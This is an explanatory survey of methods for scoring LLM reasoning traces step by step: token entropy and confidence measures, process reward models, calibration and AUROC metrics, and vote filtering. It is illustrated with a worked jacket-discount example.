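# Judging reasoning traces by step-level confidence and process reward scores

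## Reasoning steps, traces and what a score can be about

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token and samples one. Models do better on hard questions when they write out their working before they answer, and current systems often write thousands of tokens of working. The reasoning trace is this working together with the final answer.

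When a model shows its reasoning, a reader can check which parts are sound. Nobody has time to read every trace, so researchers have looked for ways to automate the checking. They split the trace into steps, give each step a number (a step score), and often combine the step scores into a single trace score. Engineers use these scores to pick the best of several traces for the same question, to stop a trace that is going badly, to send doubtful answers to a person, and to reward good reasoning during training. All of these uses depend on what the scores measure, and researchers have meant different things by them.

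### Cutting a trace into steps

There is no agreed definition of a step, as *TRACES* (2026) concluded after reviewing the methods in use. Early work avoided the problem by making models write in steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treated a solution as a sequence of lines, the last of which gives the answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trained its model to write one step per line so that people could grade each line.

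Current reasoning models write more freely, and most researchers split their traces at every blank line. This rule is crude because a blank line can fall in the middle of a code snippet, a long derivation or a list of cases, and a model that uses few blank lines yields few steps. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) therefore splits only where the blank line follows the end of a sentence. Models also tend to put blank lines before and after an equation, as *StepWiser* (2025) illustrates. This puts the equation and its explanation in separate steps, and neither can be assessed alone. *StepWiser* teaches the model to mark its own segments instead, each a complete logical move. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) has a model go through the finished trace one sentence or line at a time and decide, with a single token, whether a new step begins. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*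 (2025) splits at the word "Alternatively", which gives a few long steps, roughly one for each approach.

Some methods ignore the meaning of the text and score a fixed window of tokens. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) averages token-level scores over windows such as the first 1,000 tokens of a trace or the last 500. This is convenient for a quantity that exists at every token, but a window that starts halfway through an equation is hard to call true or false. When a model uses tools or talks to a user, its tool calls and replies provide the step boundaries. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, 2025) counts each formula as a step when a model solves school mathematics by sending formulas to a calculator, and each reply as a step in a question-answering dialogue.

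The choice of unit affects the results. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, independently of one another. A flawless trace then has an 18% chance of at least one flag if it is divided into 10 steps, and a 55% chance if the same reasoning is divided into 40.

### The jacket

A shop prices a jacket at $80, cuts the price by 25%, and then cuts it by a further 20%. What does the jacket now cost? A model writes:

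1. 25% of 80 is 20.
2. The price is 60.
3. 20% of 80 is 16.
4. 60 minus 16 is 44.
5. The answer is 44.

The right answer is 48, because the second cut applies to the reduced price and takes off 12. The arithmetic in every line of the trace is correct, but step 3 calculates the second cut from the wrong price. Step 4 validly subtracts that wrong amount, and step 5 reports the result. A score for one of these steps might be about any of three things.

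A score might be about step correctness, meaning whether the step is true and follows from what precedes it. Step 3 fails because nothing in the question justifies taking 20% of the original price. Step 4 is harder to judge because it is valid in itself but useless as part of the solution. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) handles such cases by labelling prefixes instead of isolated steps, where a prefix is the question and the trace up to and including a given step. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too, so steps 1 and 2 count as right and steps 3, 4 and 5 as wrong. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first wrong step, so the task was only to find the first error.

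The first error can be hard to locate. A grader who read step 3 as only a remark about the number 80 would put the first error at step 4. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three frontier models and looked for the first false step in each. They counted any step that commits to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the trace's own earlier reasoning. They did not count an abandoned approach unless it contained a false claim, or a plausible claim just because it lacked a proof. Physicists labelled most of the traces, and two language models labelled all of them by debate. The two sets of labels agreed on whether a trace contained an error in 79.3% of cases. Where both sets marked a first false step, it was the same step only 51.4% of the time. Any accuracy figure for step scores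 depends on labels of roughly this kind.

A score might instead be about success probability, which Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, define as the chance that a given model, continuing from the prefix, reaches the correct final answer. The estimate is the share of sampled continuations, or rollouts, that end correctly. If 7 of 8 rollouts from step 2 of the jacket trace end at 48, but only 2 of 8 do from step 3, in which the model goes back and corrects the base, the estimates are 0.875 and 0.25. Some researchers turn the share into a yes-or-no label and, as *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes, count a step as right if even one rollout succeeds, as step 3 would be here.

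The probability of success from a given prefix depends on the model and on how many tokens it may generate. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, cut traces at many points and sampled continuations of about 1,000 tokens. For one small model, some problems seemed to become solvable partway through the trace, as if the model had reached an insight. When allowed 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems from the first 16 tokens of the trace, so the apparent insight was the point at which the remaining work fitted within the shorter limit.

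Last, a score might be about whether the final answer is correct. This is a property of the whole trace, and it is easy to check with an answer key. Here, comparing 44 with 48 shows that the answer is wrong, but it doesn't show where the trace went wrong, and the wrong answer doesn't make steps 1 and 2 incorrect.

Researchers have not always distinguished whether a step is correct from whether it is likely to lead to the right solution. Uesato and colleagues asked their annotators to mark the first "major mistake", by which they meant either a step that states something incorrect or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. The term "process reward model", the usual name for a model trained to score steps, is also ambiguous. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some authors use it for a predictor of step correctness and others for an estimator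 of eventual success.

### How the three come apart

Suppose the jacket trace continued after step 4 by applying the second cut to 60, taking off 12 and leaving 48. Step 3 would still be wrong, but the final answer would be right. Among the 237 physics traces of Yeadon and colleagues, 24 reached the correct answer despite an error in the reasoning. In 8 of these, the model repaired the error or made it in an exploratory branch. Another 7 contained a false side claim, and 7 contained a numerical or algebraic slip that left the answer correct. The argument for the answer itself failed in only 2. However, *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* examined how the correctness of the first step affects the final answer, and found that the ability of reasoning models to correct themselves is overstated.

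The opposite case is a correct step that the model cannot continue from successfully. If the first lines of the jacket trace were replaced with "the price is 80 × 0.75 × 0.8", the trace would be correct and one calculation away from the answer. But a model that is bad at decimals may get that calculation wrong in every rollout, which makes the step's estimated success probability zero. *SCAN* (2025) identifies this as a main source of noise in labels that come from rollouts, because they measure the potential of the model that completes the trace, and that model makes mistakes.

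A model can also reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. "25% and 20% make 40%; 40% of 80 is 32; the price is 48" contains a false sum but gives the correct price. Mavi and colleagues found that their model reached the right answer through flawed steps in 60 of 879 test cases. In one case, about the ages of Mico and Marco, the model assumed that they were 5 and 15, which the question does not mention. Its answer was still right because only the sum of the ages mattered. Frontier models also do this, but rarely. In one of the two unsound arguments that Yeadon and colleagues found, the question was whether a certain resonance frequency of a violin falls when the player fits a mute. The model argued that an amplitude falls. The frequency also falls, but for a different reason.

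How often a trace with an error still reaches the correct answer depends heavily on the material. In the physics traces, 24 of the 107 with an error did so, or 22%. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) reports 49.5% for questions about supplied documents. Its test set consists of traces on which language-model judges disagreed, so it is harder than a sample from ordinary use. It also defines error more broadly, counting a true claim as unfaithful if the documents do not support it. The paper also reports traces in which every step was faithful but the answer was wrong.

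### Four sources of step scores

Token entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens while writing the step. Agreement scores measure how often continuations sampled from the same point, or other solutions to the same question, agree. A self-assigned grade is a number the model writes when asked how confident it is in the step. A process reward model is trained on labelled steps to score new ones.

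None of these directly measures step correctness. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, distinguish a model's certainty from a step's reliability, since a model may give high probability to every token of a flawed step and low probability to a correct step that is novel. Step 3 of the jacket trace could easily be a flawed step with high token probabilities, because what follows "20% of 80 is" is easy to predict. A process reward model has a different limitation if its output is read as a success probability. Park and colleagues point out that this probability depends on which model continues the trace and how, and that the reward model does not receive this information.

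### False acceptances, false alarms and three measures

Acting on a score requires a threshold. A step or trace passes if it scores above the threshold and is flagged if it scores below. A false acceptance is a wrong step or trace that passes, and a false alarm is a correct one that is flagged. The more common term "false positive" is best avoided here because papers use it differently. Work on process reward models uses it for false acceptances. Mavi and colleagues treat errors as the positive class, so their false positives are false alarms. Lightman and colleagues use it for solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

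Either rate on its own is easy to make small. In the study by Yeadon and colleagues, language models read the physics traces without an answer key and flagged those that seemed to contain an error. DeepSeek V4 Flash accepted only 2.8% of the flawed traces, but it also flagged 92.2% of the sound ones. Fable 5 accepted 27.4% of the flawed traces and flagged 3.9% of the sound ones.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right item scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose the five steps of the jacket trace receive the scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.92, 0.70 and 0.60, and only steps 1 and 2 are right. The right step scores higher in five of the six pairs of a right and a wrong step, so the AUROC is 0.83. In the remaining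 pair, step 2 scores lower than step 3. Any threshold that passes step 2 therefore also passes step 3, where the reasoning first goes wrong, even though the AUROC is fairly high.

AUROC depends only on order, so it would be the same if someone halved every score. Calibration is about the numbers themselves: of the items with a score of 0.9, about 90% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts items into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share of right items in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

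ECE = Σ (items in bin ÷ all items) × |average score in bin − share right in bin|

Suppose that ten traces score 0.9 and 6 of them are right, while another ten score 0.5 and 5 of them are right. The gaps between score and accuracy are 0.3 and 0. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size, which is 0.15.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the truth, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0. A right trace with a score of 0.9 contributes 0.01 and a wrong one contributes 0.81. The twenty traces have a Brier score of 0.29, where lower is better. Unlike ECE, the Brier score needs no bins, but it does not normally reach zero even for perfectly calibrated scores, because a score of 0.5 contributes 0.25 whether the trace is right or wrong.

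A score can have low calibration error and still be uninformative. Eleven of the twenty traces are right, so a scorer that gave every trace 0.55 would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of about 0.25. It would beat the scorer above on both measures without distinguishing any trace from another. Park and colleagues warn of this collapse. A score can also separate right answers from wrong ones well but be poorly calibrated. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), the answer probabilities of one model, Microsoft-Decision-1, did so with an AUROC of 0.811 on a set of diagnostic cases, but the model was markedly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.331. Such a score is adequate for choosing the highest-scoring of several candidates, where only order matters, but not for deciding when a model should decline to answer.

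### Ranking questions and ranking traces

A high AUROC can also mislead when it pools answers to different questions. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model answers two questions ten times each. On the easy question, nine answers are right and all ten receive a score of 1. On the hard question, one answer is right and all ten receive a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question, because every score there is tied. The score separates the easy question from the hard one but doesn't help pick the right answer to either.

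The general relation is a weighted average. If λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both traces answer the same question, then

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions)

λ is tiny when there are many questions. Zhou and colleagues tested four token-level certainty scores on five models and three benchmarks, and on average 99% of the pairs contained traces from different questions. For the score they favoured, which measures the gap between the most probable next token and the twentieth, the AUROC was 0.801 on pairs from different questions and 0.583 on pairs from the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, which hides the weak same-question result. The AUROC was higher on pairs from different questions in all 60 combinations of model, benchmark and score.

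Bulut shows that differences in question difficulty alone can produce a high pooled AUROC. A score that depends only on the question gives every trace for that question the same value, so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5, but its pooled AUROC can take any value. On 192,315 published traces from the model DeepSeek-R1, he scored each trace by how often the other attempts at the same problem succeeded, which for most problems meant a single other attempt. This score uses nothing from the trace itself, yet its pooled AUROC was 0.873. He then rebuilt a probe from the literature, a small classifier that predicts success from a model's internal activations four tokens into the trace. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, but its within-question AUROC was 0.496 on the 22 problems with enough failures to make that comparison.

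Picking the best of several traces sampled for one question requires within-question ranking. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) measures this directly by taking pairs of responses to one question, exactly one of them correct, and counting how often the correct one has the higher confidence. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good within-question ranking. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a perfectly calibrated model that makes two guesses at one question, with confidence 1/2 in each, and three guesses at another, with confidence 1/3 in each. One guess at each question is right, but the confidences can't identify it because they are equal. Ranking between questions is useful for other purposes, such as deciding which questions deserve more samples or a stronger model.

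The difficulty effect does not fully explain how well confidence scores perform. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe on finished answers had an AUROC of about 0.65 on answers to the same question, which was lower than its overall AUROC on every dataset but well above chance. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared only attempts at equally difficult questions, across nine benchmarks and four models, and found that models' stated confidence still separated right from wrong attempts with an AUROC of 0.74. This is a strong result, but equally difficult questions can differ in other ways, and a score may reflect those differences without helping to choose among answers to the same question.

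The same arithmetic applies to steps. Hard problems produce more wrong steps, so a score that gave every step of a hard problem the same low value and every step of an easy one the same high value would have a good pooled AUROC without identifying which steps were wrong. Comparing steps within one trace, as in the six pairs from the jacket example, removes that advantage.

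## Entropy and log-probability of the tokens in a step

The step scores that need the least computation use numbers that a model already computes as it writes. At each position, the model calculates a raw value, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Researchers reduce these probabilities to one number in several ways and call most of the results "confidence", although they measure different things.

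### Measures for a single position

Let p(j) be the probability of token j at some position and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Logarithms are natural unless stated otherwise.

The simplest measure is the log-probability of the token the model wrote. It is 0 for a token with probability 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches 0. Perplexity, a common measure of language models, is the exponential of the negative average log-probability, so a text with a higher average log-probability has a lower perplexity.

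Token entropy takes in the whole distribution:

H = −Σ p(j) × log p(j)

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and log V when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. Wang, Yu and colleagues point out in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) that entropy belongs to a position, not to a word. The same word can therefore occur twice in a trace with quite different entropies.

Vocabularies are large, and software often returns the probabilities of only the most probable tokens. In *Think Just Enough*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) take the top 20 tokens, rescale their probabilities to sum to 1, and compute the entropy with base-2 logarithms. The result is in bits and is 1.44 times the natural-log figure. This estimate never exceeds the full entropy because it leaves out the unlikely tokens.

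Self-certainty, which Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) introduced in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, measures how far the distribution is from uniform:

self-certainty = −(1/V) × Σ log(V × p(j))

It is 0 for a uniform distribution and rises as the distribution becomes more peaked. Every token in the vocabulary has equal weight in the sum, however improbable.

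Finally, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, the paper that introduced the DeepConf method, define token confidence over the k most probable tokens:

token confidence = −(1/k) × Σ log p(j), summed over the top k

Token confidence, the negative average log-probability of the k most likely tokens, measures how peaked the distribution is. It gives no special weight to the token the model wrote. When one token takes nearly all the probability, the other k − 1 share the little that remains, so their log-probabilities are very negative and the negated average is large. With k = 1, those other tokens would be left out, and the measure would be highest for the flattest distributions.

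If k equals the vocabulary size V, token confidence equals self-certainty plus the constant log V. Fu and colleagues also call the average of their measure over a trace "self-certainty", although they include only the top k tokens. The two papers' self-certainty figures are therefore not comparable.

### Two distributions worked through

Suppose the model chooses among only five tokens at each position. After "20% of 80 is", it gives "16" a probability of 0.96 and each of the other four 0.01. At the start of a new line, it gives "The" 0.30, "So" 0.25, "Then" 0.20, "Now" 0.15 and "Next" 0.10. With so few tokens, we can use the top three in place of the top 20.

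| Measure | Peaked | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, if the model writes the likeliest token | −0.04 | −1.20 |
| Log-probability, if it writes the least likely token | −4.61 | −2.30 |
| Token entropy | 0.22 | 1.54 |
| Entropy from the top three, rescaled | 0.11 | 1.09 |
| Self-certainty | 2.08 | 0.07 |
| Token confidence, k = 3 | 3.08 | 1.40 |

The exponential of the entropy is the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. It is 1.25 for the peaked distribution and 4.7 for the flat one.

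Now suppose that sampling picks one of the 1% tokens at the peaked position, so that the model mistakenly writes "20% of 80 is 18". The log-probability of the written token is −4.61, the lowest in the table. Entropy, self-certainty and token confidence depend only on the distribution, so they do not change and still indicate high certainty.

Self-certainty can also change greatly when entropy barely does. If "16" stays at 0.96, but one of the other tokens gets 0.0397 and the remaining three get 0.0001 each, entropy falls only from 0.22 to 0.17, while self-certainty more than doubles, from 2.08 to 4.57. The increase comes almost entirely from tokens that the model would hardly ever write.

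### From tokens to a step

A step has many tokens and needs one number. Take two steps of the jacket trace with invented probabilities for the tokens that the model wrote:

- Step 2, "The price is 60": 0.40, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99
- Step 3, "20% of 80 is 16": 0.60, 0.99, 0.99, 0.60, 0.60, 0.99

The mean log-probability is −0.24 for step 2, which is correct, and −0.26 for step 3, which is wrong, so the correct step scores slightly higher. The minimum is −0.92 for step 2 and −0.51 for step 3, so the wrong step scores higher, because the line in step 2 could have begun in many ways. The maximum is −0.01 for both and will be close to zero for almost any step, since nearly every step contains a token that the context makes almost certain. With entropy the roles are reversed, so the maximum identifies the least certain position and the minimum is uninformative.

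The mean log-probability of a step can hide one unlikely token among many likely ones. The minimum catches that token, but it tends to fall as steps get longer, because a longer step has more chances to include an unlikely token. *From Tokens to Steps* (Purohit, Narayanam and Pal, 2026) uses the minimum anyway because it is stricter. In its system, a small model drafts each step and a larger one rewrites the step if its score is too low. The score combines the lowest log-probability in the step with an attention-based measure of how strongly each token draws on the question and earlier steps. With a pair of mathematics models, the full system correctly answered 85.4% of the 500 MATH500 problems. A version without the attention measure reached 83.2%, and the larger model alone reached 83.0%, so the log-probability check alone added little accuracy.

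*Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compromises between the mean and the minimum by averaging the probabilities of the least likely 10% of tokens in a trace. *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) instead restricts which tokens count. It takes the maximum entropy over computed numbers only, meaning numbers that do not appear in the question. This excludes uncertainty about words like "so" and "then". On the jacket problem, it would also exclude the token that matters, because the error in step 3 is the choice of 80 as the base, and 80 appears in the question. It would even exclude the computed result of step 1, "25% of 80 is 20", because the question mentions a 20% cut.

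The meaning of "step entropy" also needs checking. In *Entropy-based Exploration Conduction for Multi-step Reasoning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) take one logit for each token written in the step, apply a softmax across these logits, and compute the entropy of the resulting distribution. This measures how evenly the logits are spread over the step, not how uncertain the model was about any token. If every token had the same logit, the step would have the highest possible entropy even if the model had been almost certain of each token. The method also computes the variance of ordinary token entropy within the step, and uses changes in the two measures to decide whether to continue a line of reasoning, branch or stop.

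### What makes entropy high

Three tokens in step 3, "20", "is" and "80", each had a probability of 0.60. The model might have begun with "The second cut" instead of "20", or written an equals sign instead of "is", and neither change would have affected the reasoning. It might also have written "60" instead of "80", which would have led to the right answer. Because the three probabilities are identical, they don't show which choice mattered.

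High entropy can come from a choice of wording, a choice among valid methods (subtracting 25% or multiplying by 0.75), or doubt about a fact. Only the last is a direct reason to distrust the step. Semantic entropy is meant to remove the effect of wording by grouping sampled texts by meaning, but it needs extra samples, whereas token entropy comes from a single pass.

Wang and colleagues measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B generated while solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and 20% were above 0.672. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus", "because", "suppose" and "assume". Those with the lowest were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because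 they see them as the points where a trace can go in different directions.

Two experiments support this view. In the first, the researchers varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, separately for forking tokens and for the other tokens. Lowering it hurt accuracy more at forking tokens than the same reduction did elsewhere. Raising it did less harm at forking tokens than at the others, where it could produce nonsense. In the second, they trained models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers, but updated them only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. For a model with 32 billion parameters, this beat training on all tokens by 7.71 and 11.04 percentage points on two years of AIME. Training only on the other 80% made results markedly worse.

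These experiments show that some forking tokens are decisions that matter, but not that most are. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified planning tokens by their function, as the phrases that set a solution's strategy. Most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the others reflected variations in phrasing or calculation that left the approach unchanged. A step with a high-entropy token is therefore more likely to contain a strategic choice than one without, although the token itself usually isn't a strategic choice.

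Pathak and colleagues sorted the most frequent low-probability tokens in traces from nine models into two classes. The first contains words such as "Okay", "Alright" and "Just", which have low probability because they are largely interchangeable as openings. They call these decision-point tokens, which is confusing next to the work on forks, since the choice here doesn't affect the logic. The second contains words that express uncertainty, such as "messed", "confuse" and "misunderstood". They take the low probability of these words as a sign of genuine uncertainty in the reasoning. But the words signal doubt through their meaning, which a reader could recognize without any probabilities, and "messed" may be improbable just because it is rare. A score built on low probabilities treats both classes alike, so a model with a chatty style can look less reliable than a terse one that makes the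 same mistakes.

There is a mathematical statement of what entropy can contribute. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, consider the mutual information between the next token and the final outcome, which is how much, on average, learning the token would tell an observer who already has the prefix about whether the answer will be right. They show that

information about the outcome ≤ token entropy

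Entropy is thus an upper limit on the information that the choice of token carries about the outcome, not an estimate of it. If the five openings in the flat distribution above all lead to the right answer equally often, the entropy is 1.54 and the information is zero. At the half of positions where Wang and colleagues found an entropy below 0.01, the information must be close to zero.

### Why low entropy does not mean true

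That bound implies that the choice at a low-entropy position makes little difference on average, but the outcome may already be bad by then. In step 3, the model is nearly certain of "16" after it has chosen the wrong base.

In the invented figures, "80" had a probability of 0.60, which showed at least some uncertainty about the base. A model that had misread the question from the start might give "80" a probability of 0.99. No token in the step would then show any uncertainty, so the error could not be detected from the mean, the minimum or a carefully chosen subset of tokens. The same can happen when a model has learned a common mistake.

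The effects of an error sometimes show up in later steps. Kang and colleagues give an example in which a model makes a mistake in the first step of solving a quadratic equation. The later steps contain no new mistakes, but their self-certainty is lower than that of the corresponding steps in a correct solution. Perplexity hardly differs between the two. This is only one example, and the low scores fall on the valid later steps rather than on the step that introduced the error.

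Text can also be predictable for reasons unrelated to its content. Pathak and colleagues describe a trace in which Phi-4-Reasoning, solving a problem about how many pages a day someone reads, correctly divides 249 by 3 to get 83, then repeats variations of "I'll produce final answer" for about 8,600 characters. Repeated text is very easy to predict, and the trace ranked in the 96th percentile for confidence. In the same study, Qwen2.5-Math's wrong traces on a set of simple word problems had higher average confidence than its correct ones.

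### Access, temperature and training

None of these measures can be computed when a provider returns only text, because they all require probabilities. If the provider returns the top 20 log-probabilities at each position, an engineer can compute token confidence and an estimate of entropy, but not self-certainty, which needs the whole vocabulary. The result also depends on k, the number of top tokens included. When Sharma and Chopra tested GPT-OSS-20B on graduate-level science questions, the average entropy for correct answers rose from 0.69 bits with the top 5 tokens to more than 0.84 with the top 20. The separation between correct and incorrect answers hardly changed, so a smaller k may be good enough, but a threshold set with one k does not carry over to another.

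Sampling temperature has a larger effect. The model divides its logits by the temperature T before applying the softmax, so a low temperature sharpens every distribution. If the two distributions above are for T = 1, lowering T to 0.5 reduces the entropy of the flat one from 1.54 to 1.40 and that of the peaked one from 0.22 to 0.004. Computing the probabilities at T = 1, whatever temperature was used for sampling, removes this distortion. Temperature still has some influence, because a higher setting makes the model write unlikely tokens more often, which changes the trace itself. Wang and colleagues sampled at 1.0, Sharma and Chopra at 0.7, and Kang and colleagues at 0.6. A cut-off such as 0.672 therefore applies only to the setting that produced it.

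Training changes the probabilities too. Wang and colleagues followed a 14-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning and found that the high-entropy positions stayed mostly the same. At the end, 86.67% of the top fifth of positions by entropy were also in the top fifth for the original model. Training mainly changed the amount of entropy at those positions. Wang and Zhang change entropy on purpose by giving a larger reward for a correct answer, and a larger penalty for a wrong one, when the highest entropy among the computed numbers is low. This pushes the model to be certain only when it is right.

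Other training can lower entropy without making it more informative. When He and colleagues updated a model only on the low-entropy tokens of successful traces, its entropy collapsed, and it solved fewer problems than the original model when each had 256 attempts per problem. One model can also have lower entropy than another without its entropy being better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Sharma and Chopra tested two models on the same science questions. The older one, Llama 3.3 70B, did not have the reinforcement learning used for reasoning models. It averaged 0.242 bits for correct answers and 0.255 for incorrect ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.576 and 0.728. The paper attributes the contrast to reinforcement learning, which is plausible, but the models also differ in size, architecture and training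 data, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

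## How well token-level confidence predicts a correct answer

A gap in average entropy between correct and incorrect answers is useful only if it is wide enough to show which individual traces are correct. Some researchers check this by computing an AUROC over many finished traces. Others use the scores to help choose a system's answer and check whether accuracy rises. The second test is usually harder to pass, because it requires ranking traces for the same question.

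### DeepConf

DeepConf, the method of Fu and colleagues, builds on token confidence, which is high where the next-token distribution is peaked. They object to averaging it over the whole trace because long confident stretches can hide a short breakdown. Instead they average it over a sliding window of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens that ends at each token in turn, and call the result group confidence. They then reduce a trace to one number in several ways:

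- Lowest group confidence is the value of the least confident window.
- Bottom-10% confidence is the mean over the least confident tenth of the windows.
- Tail confidence is the average over the last 2,048 tokens.

These windows are much longer than most steps. On a trace as short as the jacket example, tail confidence is the average over the whole text.

Fu and colleagues tested the scores on five open models, using four sets of competition mathematics problems and a set of graduate-level science questions. They generated a pool of 4,096 complete traces for each problem. For each run, they drew 512 traces from the pool and took a vote, and they reported the average accuracy over 64 runs. A weighted vote counts each trace in proportion to its confidence. A filtered vote does the same but includes only the most confident 10% of traces (about 51) or 90%.

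Weighting votes by mean confidence has almost no effect on average accuracy by itself. Over 23 combinations of model and benchmark, the plain majority vote and the weighted vote both averaged 83.0%. In a hypothetical case where 312 traces reach the same wrong answer and 200 reach the right one, weighting reverses the result only if the average confidence of the right traces is more than 1.56 times that of the wrong ones. The small effect of weighting suggests that traces for the same question seldom differ that much in confidence.

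Filtering changes accuracy more, raising it in some cases and lowering it in others. The table gives accuracy in percent on AIME25 and on HMMT25, a set of 30 problems from another American mathematics competition.

| Benchmark and model | Majority vote | Top 10% by mean | Top 10% by lowest window | Top 10% by tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT25, DeepSeek-8B | 69.6 | 84.3 | 79.0 | 83.9 |
| HMMT25, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.9 | 80.3 | 92.0 | 88.9 |
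| AIME25, DeepSeek-8B | 82.3 | 88.6 | 87.3 | 87.4 |
| AIME25, Qwen3-8B | 82.6 | 74.0 | 77.9 | 75.7 |
| AIME25, GPT-OSS-120B | 97.0 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 99.9 |

These results only modestly support the argument against averaging over the whole trace. Over all 23 combinations, filtering by the mean gave 83.9%, by the lowest window 84.4% and by the tail 84.5%. The mean did slightly better than the local scores with DeepSeek-8B, but it caused the largest loss in the table, with GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT25.

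The problem sets are small, so these differences are uncertain. On 30 problems, the gain from 69.6% to 83.9% amounts to about four problems, and the loss from 92.9% to 88.9% amounts to about one. Repeating the vote 64 times does not remove this uncertainty, because every run uses the same problems and draws from the same pool of traces.

### Why the same filter can help and harm

When two answers compete, the right one wins a filtered vote, leaving aside the small effect of the weights, if

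right traces × share of them that pass > wrong traces × share of them that pass

In the example with 312 wrong and 200 right traces, the filter corrects the vote if right traces pass more than 1.56 times as often as wrong ones. For instance, the right answer would win if 35 of the 200 right traces and 16 of the 312 wrong ones passed. Filtering can change a result that weighting does not, because passing depends only on the order of the scores, and pass rates can differ by this factor even when the scores differ by a few percent.

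Suppose 400 traces for a question are right and 112 are wrong. The majority vote is correct, but filtering makes it wrong if wrong traces pass at more than 3.57 times the rate of right ones. For example, the wrong answer wins if 30 of the 112 wrong traces pass and only 21 of the 400 right ones do. This could happen if the wrong traces share a misreading of the question and have high confidence throughout, while the right ones have low confidence at the difficult steps. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to cases like this, in which confidence concentrates on an incorrect answer.

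How much a filter helps also depends on the model's accuracy without it. On HMMT25, DeepSeek-8B's majority vote was wrong on about nine problems, which the filter could correct. With GPT-OSS-120B, the filter had only about two wrong results to correct and 28 correct ones it could make wrong. A filter of the same quality would therefore tend to help DeepSeek-8B more.

On AIME25, confident traces were more often right in one of the two models, DeepSeek-8B and Qwen3-8B, and more often wrong in the other. Starting accuracy cannot explain this difference, because it was almost the same for both. The likely reason is their training, since both models were given the same problems and have the same architecture. DeepSeek-8B is a Qwen3-8B model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

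Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) found the same weakness in Qwen3-8B in a separate experiment. In *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, they sampled five traces per question and picked the one with the lowest entropy. On AIME25, this rule gave Qwen3-8B an accuracy of 60%, compared with 67% for an average trace, but it raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 40% to 48%.

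Keeping more traces lowers the risk of losing accuracy but also removes most of the gain. Fu and colleagues ranked traces by lowest group confidence and compared keeping the top 10% with keeping the top 90% in 20 combinations of model and mathematics benchmark. Keeping the top 10% raised accuracy in 12 combinations and lowered it in 8, with changes from −4.69 to +9.38 percentage points and an average gain of 1.22. Keeping the top 90% changed accuracy by between −0.21 and +0.73 points, with an average gain of 0.17. DeepConf can also stop a trace as soon as the confidence in a window of tokens falls below a threshold set from 16 initial traces. Combined with ending the sampling once the votes agree, this saved up to 84.7% of the tokens.

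### The end of the trace

Tail confidence does well because the beginning of a trace contains little information about whether the answer will be right. When Fu and colleagues ranked traces by confidence in the first 10% of their tokens and kept the top tenth, average accuracy was 81.9%, lower than with a plain majority vote. When they used the last 10% of tokens instead, it was 84.6%. They explain that the model mostly uses early tokens to restate the problem and plan an approach.

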